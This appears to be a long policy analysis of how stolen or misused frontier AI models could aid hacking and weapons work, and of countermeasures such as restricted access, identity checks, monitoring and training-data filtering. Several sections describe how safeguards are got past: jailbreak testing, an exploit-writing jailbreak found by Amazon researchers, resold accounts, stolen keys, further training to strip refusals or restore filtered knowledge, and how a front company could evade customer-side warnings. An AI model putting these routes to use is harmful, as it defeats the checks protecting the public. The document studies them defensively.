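The best-known theft of nuclear technology shows what can happen when governments know about a theft and do little. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in May 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Dutch intelligence started watching him soon afterwards because he asked about technical matters outside his own work. Even so, Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate advanced centrifuge designs in late 1974, which gave him 16 days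 of unsupervised access to them.

His employer moved him away from enrichment work in October 1975. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. He was supposedly going on holiday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*.

The Dutch could have arrested Khan. Dawn reports that Ruud Lubbers, then economy minister and later prime minister, said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

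Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after Khan left, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The United States cut off aid in 1979 when it learned about the enrichment plant, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan as an ally and did not impose meaningful sanctions. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983. An appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken.

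By then Khan was ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies missed his change from buyer to seller. His network supplied Iran from about the late 1980s, Libya from 1997, and probably North Korea. In October 2003, nearly 28 years after the theft, authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. One container of parts on the ship still got through, and Libya reported it in March 2004.

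Premise 3 is that discovery comes too late to undo the theft or the harm. Khan's case supports the claim about theft, because nobody could take the designs back and his customers received machines based on them. It gives weaker support to the claim about harm, because governments had about ten years between the theft and the first bomb's worth of uranium. They knew who the thief was, and for most of that time they chose to watch him or had other priorities. They finally stopped a shipment by seizing metal parts, which Khan's customers could not copy the way they could copy a drawing.

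### Responses that help after someone has read the information

A government can't make people forget what they learned from a stolen model, but it can still make the information less useful. How much time it has depends on what the thief wants to do. Building an enrichment plant takes years. A biological project could be much faster and easier to hide, and an intrusion into a government network may be over in hours.

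The main response to the hacking risk is to fix software flaws. A developer that learns its model was stolen still has the same model as the thief, so it can search for the flaws the thief is likely to find and warn whoever can repair them. This can work on a large scale. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw seven days, on average, before a fix for it exists, and according to Fortune (2026), AI can find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders are left exposed. A fix also does nothing about files that a thief has already taken, and while a ministry can change a stolen password, a stolen weapon design remains correct.

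For biology, the most useful response is to control materials, such as by having synthetic DNA companies screen their orders. A government that hears of a theft could ask these companies to screen more strictly and warn laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. This would help most against small groups, because a state can make its own DNA, and a laboratory that already has the virus, as the bird flu researcher's group probably did, has less need to order anything.

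Controls on materials are stronger still for nuclear weapons, because a project needs fissile material and specialised equipment that few companies make. The Khan case suggests that these controls work even decades after the designs have spread, if governments are willing to use them.

All of these responses depend on the developer telling someone about the theft. A company may hesitate because an announcement could frighten customers and investors, or because it isn't certain that anything was taken. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but these laws don't help if the developer hasn't noticed the theft.

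Prosecution mostly works by deterring theft beforehand, among people who live where the police can reach them. A US jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding, but the Dutch never got Khan into a courtroom. Punishing a state is even harder. The Arms Control Association notes that American laws passed in 1985 to penalise Pakistan for its nuclear programme had no effect.

### Limits on using a stolen model

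A thief who still has questions to ask the model needs chips to run it. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes. That is just enough for the trillion-parameter model in the example, but the thief would probably want a second server to have room for long conversations.

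Export controls on chips are unlikely to stop a large state from using a stolen model to advise a weapons programme. The programme might need only a few dozen conversations at a time, and a large state could easily get the two servers needed to run them. The controls could do more to limit a hacking campaign that runs thousands of agents at once. A terrorist group would find the hardware harder to buy and would probably have to rent it, which would give cloud companies a chance to notice a suspicious customer. Even where denying chips prevents further use of the model, it can't take back information the model has already provided.

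A stolen model also becomes outdated. Anthropic warned around the time it widened access to Mythos that competitors might release similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Open-weight models may not be far behind. CBS News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but, by Moonshot's own account, beats Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If a stolen model's lead lasts 6 to 12 months and the developer takes the median 122 days to discover a spy, between a third and two-thirds of that lead will have passed before anyone starts to respond.

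The short lead limits the harm a theft can add, because after a year or so a thief may have little that other people cannot download. But it also means that a stolen model is most valuable in the first months, when the developer is least likely to know about the theft. Anything the thief learns in those months about growing a virus or running a centrifuge will still be true after the model is obsolete.

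## Restricting who may use the most capable models

A developer can do little about a copy of its model once someone else has it, so developers and the US government now try to decide in advance who may use the most capable models. They have tried five kinds of restriction, often several at once.

A developer can withhold a model so that only its own staff use it, or release it only to organisations it chooses. Under trusted access, anyone may apply, but the developer unlocks the riskier abilities only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A developer can also exclude people because of their location or nationality, whatever they want the model for. Or it can leave the model open to everyone and use a classifier to send risky requests to a weaker model.

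| Restriction | Effect on unauthorised use | Effect on distillation | Effect on weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Leaves only insiders and intruders | Gives outsiders no answers to copy | Can keep the weights on fewer machines |
| Selected organisations | Leaves few accounts to steal or borrow | Makes a large campaign stand out | Small, if several companies run the model |
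| Trusted access | Forces impostors through checks | Makes thousands of fake accounts harder to open | Almost none |
| Exclusion by country | Stops people who are honest about where they are | Resellers get round it | None |
| Weaker model for risky requests | Reduces what a stolen account can do | Protects only what the classifier covers | None |

The last column is mostly empty because these restrictions apply to users, and someone who copies the weights doesn't need to be a user. Restrictions make weight theft harder only if they reduce how many places the model runs in or how many people can reach it. A short list of customers doesn't guarantee either. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered Anthropic's most restricted model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own.

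A model built for trusted users can be a better target for thieves than the public one. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 for biologists, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and describes trusted access as the model's primary safeguard. A thief with those weights would have fewer refusals to remove. This would only save capable thieves some work, since they could remove the refusals anyway, but it is a reason to guard such a model at least as closely as the public one.

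### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similarly capable models before long, so it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could fix flaws before then. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

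Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. This is the best evidence so far that defenders can make good use of a head start. But the count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it.

Glasswing had mixed success at restricting access to Mythos Preview. A few outsiders were using the model through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement, but Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it. Distillation requires millions of answers, which makes it much harder to hide among 50 customers than use by a few curious people.

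In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which helps more defenders but also creates more accounts to steal. If each organisation hypothetically had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

### The safeguarded release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It released Fable's counterpart, Mythos 5, at the same time but restricted access to it. If Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

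The safeguards affected some users far more than that average suggests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A virologist would have got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 nearly every time, while a lawyer might never have noticed the safeguards.

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make developing them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people doing so, and it therefore began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days.

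The fallback is also only as safe as the weaker model. Fable now sends risky biology requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Opus 5 therefore needs its own safeguards, and the switch mainly restricts access to the more advanced abilities that Opus 5 lacks.

Anthropic applied another restriction without telling the users it affected. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards make Fable 5 less effective when people use it in ways that could help build competing models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hidden limits are harder for a distiller to work around, but an innocent customer who gets a worse answer won't know to complain.

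### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

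Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

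Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had seen the same report and could check it. If the result is right, the ban kept very little hacking ability from anyone, since a foreigner who lost access to Fable could have downloaded Kimi instead.

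The government still had some reason for caution. The model was three days old, and nobody could rule out that a trick which exposed minor flaws might soon expose serious ones. A closed model can also be switched back on, whereas the harm from a successful attack may be permanent. These are reasonable grounds for a short pause, but not for restricting access by nationality, because the order as written barred a British government scientist while leaving the models available to an American criminal.

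The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies. It covered the foreign staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had already made progress toward a universal jailbreak. The government therefore shut out one of the teams most likely to find a serious version of the problem it was worried about. Foreign companies that relied on the models for security work lost access to them without warning.

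The 100 or more security specialists who asked the government to lift the ban argued that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at hacking. If other models are nearly as good, the ban did little to stop attackers, but it also can't have hurt defenders much. A stronger objection may be that the ban was sudden, because a security team that has built its work around one model can't replace it overnight.

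On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

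Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale could help prevent a repeat, because officials and developers had no agreed way in June to say how bad the problem was.

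Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with published rules and technical evidence. Bove mentions a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Allies had to wait longer than Americans for access. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it at first, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

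The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model from hundreds of millions of people, which nobody could do with a stolen copy.

### Trusted access by identity and purpose

Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
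- Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with the owner's permission. Each can have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and the US government helps review every application.

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide a registration number, and those that want Red Team Access need evidence that they do red-team work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. Selling a service based on the model requires a second approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own requests to the model. That rule is aimed at resellers, who supplied many of the users Anthropic later banned.

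OpenAI had a similar scheme by May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. In OpenAI's example, the version for verified defenders wrote code to demonstrate a published flaw but would not run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack.

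OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. The customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that an outsider has gained access. OpenAI runs a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, with two tiers that have different biological safeguards. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government and started with a few participants.

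Both companies explain what applicants have to prove, but not how many impostors they have caught, so it is easier to judge how strict the checks are than how well they work.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Checking a customer at the start doesn't reveal what happens on the account later. Anthropic began keeping records for 30 days partly to catch attackers who spread a project over many conversations and accounts. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many have strict rules about who may see their data.

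Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to deal with the warnings.

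Warning the customer about suspected misuse should work well if the customer is honest and an outsider has stolen its login, because the customer knows best whether an employee was working at 3 am. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A front company, for example, would receive the warning and could then change its behaviour to avoid another one. A lot therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses eligible customers.

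The transition to the new system is another weakness. Anthropic said that analysing each exchange and then discarding it was not enough to catch sophisticated misuse, but it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored records until the new system was ready. In October, the system was still not generally available.

### False identities are for sale

People barred from using a model can buy access under someone else's name, as the resellers' customers did during the distillation campaigns, so excluding users by country mainly stops those who obey the restriction.

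Stricter checks help against large campaigns. A reseller that needs 20,000 accounts would struggle to find 20,000 people whose faces match their passports. A spy needs only one account, though, and a state can apply through a genuine institute and its scientists, so every document in the application might be true.

An attacker can also steal the login of someone who has already passed the checks. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved stolen business logins, which are hard for it to detect without monitoring. To limit the damage, its Cyber Verification Program requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

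So the objection is largely right about states but much weaker for amateurs and large-scale distillers. Identity checks also help investigators afterwards, because an impostor has to leave a name, a face or a company registration that can be traced.

### Defenders lose tools

Attackers and defenders often make the same requests of a model. To find out what an intruder has done, an investigator has to give the model malicious code and ask how it works. This is why safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's investigators as attackers.

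Developers offer trusted access as a solution, but defenders need to have it before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. Intruders may need only hours. A large bank will probably have enrolled in advance, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may not hear of the programme until they need it.

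The order in which defenders get access also matters. Big companies and American institutions have usually gotten access to Mythos first, but most of the governments known to have suffered AI-assisted attacks in 2026 were outside the United States.

Biologists also complain that safeguards block legitimate work. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. There would be good reason for a classifier to block a request for help with such work. Anthropic says Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

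Anthropic has eased some of these restrictions. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable passes to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through questions about health and education. In September it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but not to write attacks that use them, and said users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. These changes suggest that many of the early blocks protected nobody. But they took two or three months, and a developer that waited for precise classifiers before releasing a model would have denied everyone the model's benefits during that time.

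### Open-weight models follow within months

Restricting a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equally good one. How soon that happens depends on the ability. In written biology knowledge, open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones by August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. They are further behind at turning software flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, and open-weight models were probably even further behind it. Anthropic's forecast suggests that competitors might match Mythos between December 2026 and mid-2027, but some of them will keep their weights private.

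Six months to a year is a reasonable rough estimate of the gap for the abilities developers most want to restrict. The gap could grow if American developers get better at stopping distillation. It could also disappear overnight if a leading company published its best model, or if a thief stole the model and published it.

A nine-month delay prevents the harm that would have happened during those months and gives people time to build protections. It probably helps most against hacking. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in about eight weeks, roughly a fifth of that time, and every flaw that somebody fixes during the delay stays fixed after attackers get a comparable model.

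Biology has no equivalent of a software fix, so more depends on how governments and companies use the time gained by a restriction. They could extend the screening of DNA orders or improve vaccines and tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an attempt to do the latter by giving vetted developers of biological defences access to advanced models. If nobody used the time, the restriction would only postpone the risk. To use invented numbers, suppose that making a model freely available created a 1% chance per year of an attack that killed a million people. A nine-month delay would avoid a 0.75% chance of such an attack, or 7,500 expected deaths, so even the benefit of a temporary restriction could justify some inconvenience to researchers.

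For nuclear weapons, nine months is short compared with the roughly ten years Pakistan needed to go from stolen centrifuge designs to enough uranium for a bomb. A delay in getting advice matters less if the builders are waiting for equipment.

Developers can also repeat the delay with each new model, which keeps most attackers some months behind the best defenders. This is useful in hacking, where a defender with a better model can find flaws that the attacker's model misses. It is less useful if a danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Once a free model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, it remains just as dangerous even if someone else has a better model.

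## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Access restrictions don't apply to a stolen copy of a model, and a thief can remove the trained refusals. But nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, by confining what the model learns from that material to a part of the network that is later deleted, or by training the finished model to forget it. These methods would also protect open-weight models, and much of the research comes from people who want to make those models safer to publish.

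### Filtering the training data

Data filtering happens before training. The developer defines what counts as dangerous, builds a classifier to recognise it, runs the classifier over the training documents, discards those that score above a chosen threshold, and trains the model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous documents but also more harmless ones. The classifier has to be small, because scanning an entire training set with a frontier model would cost too much.

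For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Their strictest filter used a list of terms associated with biological threats and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder filter, which had a classifier recheck some of the flagged documents, used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. Filtering greatly lowered the models' scores on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and they did no better than guessing on the harder version of the test. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

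The test is only a rough guide to danger, because it covers harmless facts related to weapons. Some of the original questions could also be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The models they trained were also far weaker than commercial ones. They trained them only until the ordinary model could answer half the original questions.

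Anthropic ran a similar experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering reduced accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in other subjects. Without filtering, the model scored 8.7 points above random guessing. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points, which they call a 33% reduction. A model that scores so close to guessing has little dangerous knowledge to lose, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

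Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that scored well in testing did not necessarily filter well. The one that did best on their test documents was based on a more capable model. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since models that small have few dangerous abilities to measure. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing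 power. For document filtering, the figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are much larger. However, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

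### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Classifiers make many mistakes at the scale of a training set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues could catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but at that setting 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Confining knowledge is meant to reduce the effect of such mistakes.

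Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, the reserved part learns from it, while the rest of the network changes little or not at all. The developer also trains the rest on harmless documents with the reserved part switched off, so that it can work without it. After training, the developer sets the numbers in the reserved part to zero, which deletes what the model stored there.

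This helps with unlabelled documents because the reserved part, once it starts to specialise, tends to absorb similar material by itself. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. One model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on one million.

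They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, it contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. But it learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

The research company AE Studio worked with Anthropic to extend this approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave each model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can keep or delete each module separately, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as the models grew. When half the training data had no labels,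 deleting modules removed considerably more knowledge than filtering the data did.

Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show how useful the models would be to someone working on a weapon. Their largest model was also small by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters would be 200 times its size.

Modules let a developer run a single model for everyone and switch on the virology module only for vetted users. But this doesn't protect against theft, because the module is stored on the same machines as the rest of the model, and a thief could copy both. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the module from the copies that serve the public and keep it somewhere harder to reach.

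### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model that already has the dangerous knowledge. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep. A short period of extra training then disrupts how the model handles the unwanted subject without changing how it handles others. This costs much less than training a new model.

Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers test this by training the altered model further and measuring how soon the ability returns. In the Wikipedia experiment, confining biology knowledge and then deleting it lasted about seven times as long as a leading unlearning method, and for Rathi and Radford's largest model, the most durable kind of filtering lasted 13 times as long. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method of suppressing knowledge can wear off even when someone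 adapts the model for an unrelated purpose. Against a capable thief, unlearning is probably not much better than trained refusals.

### How long filtering lasts

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. This is a real improvement, but the older safeguards were so fragile that the filtered models are still not very durable. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to do a little further training could do much more at little extra cost.

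They think the harder problem for an attacker would be getting suitable training material. The harmless stand-in documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The difficulty of getting this material might stop a small group. A state with a biological weapons programme would already have the experts and the material, but it would also have less need to get this knowledge from the model.

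### Biological models trained without viral data

Some AI models learn from proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a mutation will change a protein, which is useful for designing medicines but could also help someone alter a virus. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so anyone can download them without stealing them.

Leaving viruses out of the training data has become the usual precaution. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

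Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral data. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. Without viral data, increasing model size gave only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins but 99% for other proteins. However, most of the effect of removing viral data came from one family of viruses, and for some others it was close to zero.

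The removal was also easy to reverse with further training, which restored nearly all the lost performance. This took more computing power for larger models, but little even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and access to the relevant data.

A 2026 proposal would grade biological data by how much danger it could add to an AI model, much as safety rules grade laboratories by the pathogens they can handle. Most data would stay open, and only a small share would need controlled access. These controls could keep dangerous data out of new models and make it harder for someone to restore the missing knowledge to a model whose training data was filtered.

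Grading would come too late for data that is already public, including the viral protein data in this experiment. It would be more useful for new laboratory measurements, such as how particular mutations change a virus's behaviour. A state could still make its own measurements, but this would take time and skilled staff.

### Dangerous and useful biology overlap

The finding that filtering does not harm ordinary abilities depends on which abilities are counted. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of general knowledge because these subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material. Their filtered models still performed well in school and college biology, but a vaccine researcher would probably have found them much less useful. In Anthropic's experiment, too, the main drawback of an overly strict filter was worse performance in harmless chemistry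 and biology.

A developer therefore has to decide how much legitimate virology to give up, and that choice is harder to correct than a classifier setting. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards within months, but a developer that had filtered too much out of the training data would need to train the model further to restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering should work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for broad tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. The skills that make a model most useful in a laboratory probably fall between the two. A model can learn to diagnose a failed experiment from thousands of harmless papers, and no filter could remove them all without ruining the model for biologists.

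### What a filtered model can still read or work out

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models short summaries of biology papers along with questions about them, and the models did well. But the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the result shows only that the models could look up an answer, not that they could help someone carry out an experiment.

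O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document can also read it without a model. This is a good reply if the document contains everything the person needs, but it is less convincing if the person needs help understanding the document or connecting it with fifty others, which current models do well. A state could also give a stolen model documents from the state's own library. Filtering would therefore protect least against states, which are the thieves most able to steal a frontier model.

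Adding a suppression method to a filtered model made it less able to use dangerous documents, so the two precautions work better together. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but to stop working as models improve.

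A more capable model may also be able to work out missing facts from general principles. This is the main difficulty with filtering out nuclear weapons information, since the most sensitive details should not be in public training data anyway. A filter could remove public documents that come close to those details, but removing ordinary physics would make the model useless to engineers and doctors. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb from the open literature.

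Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then. A model that has to work out dangerous knowledge would write down much more of its reasoning, giving a classifier more chances to detect it. This is a good argument for filtering the training data of models that stay on the developer's servers, but a thief would run the model without the classifiers.

### Filtering does little about hacking

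Hacking skill is much harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of a particular pathogen is. Most software flaws are programming mistakes, so a model that is good at finding and fixing mistakes is also good at finding the ones an attacker could use. A developer could remove every document about computer intrusion from the training data and still have a model that can identify how programs fail. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would make the model much worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for these models.

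The experiment with removable modules doesn't show otherwise. Its cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. The deletion left the rest of the network in place, and that part had trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the model became worse at finding flaws in code. They acknowledge that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a desirable one when the two overlap heavily.

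A thief could therefore use a filtered model to break into government systems, steal the documents that the developer had left out of the training data, and give them to the model to read.

### A specialist model under stronger security

A developer could give the public a filtered model and keep a separate model for vetted biologists. Rathi and Radford suggest doing this through trusted access. The developer could make the specialist model by training the filtered model further on the missing material, rather than training a new one from scratch.

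The main advantage is that fewer copies of the dangerous knowledge would exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model runs at 20 sites and each has a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%. If only a specialist model at a single site had the dangerous knowledge, the yearly chance of that knowledge being stolen would be 1%, even if the site were no better protected than the others. A specialist model with a few hundred users could also run on more isolated machines than a model with millions.

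Today's restricted models do not provide this protection. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and GPT-5.5 probably has much of the same knowledge as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version for biologists. Offering a separate restricted model protects dangerous knowledge from theft only if the public model lacks that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the developer keep the dangerous material in a database and let a filtered model consult it only when a trusted user is asking. A thief would then have to steal the database as well as the weights. This relies on filtered models being able to use information they are given even if they did not learn it in training, an ability that is a weakness in other circumstances.

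A specialist model would still be an obvious target. Its users would need to secure their own copies of results and conversations, and a state might find it easier to recruit one of them than to steal the model. Separating the models would also do little to stop people from using the public one for hacking, because it would still need to be good at programming.

### What developers report doing

Many developers filter their training data, but they publish few details. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the leading companies could certainly filter data this way, but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that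 mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

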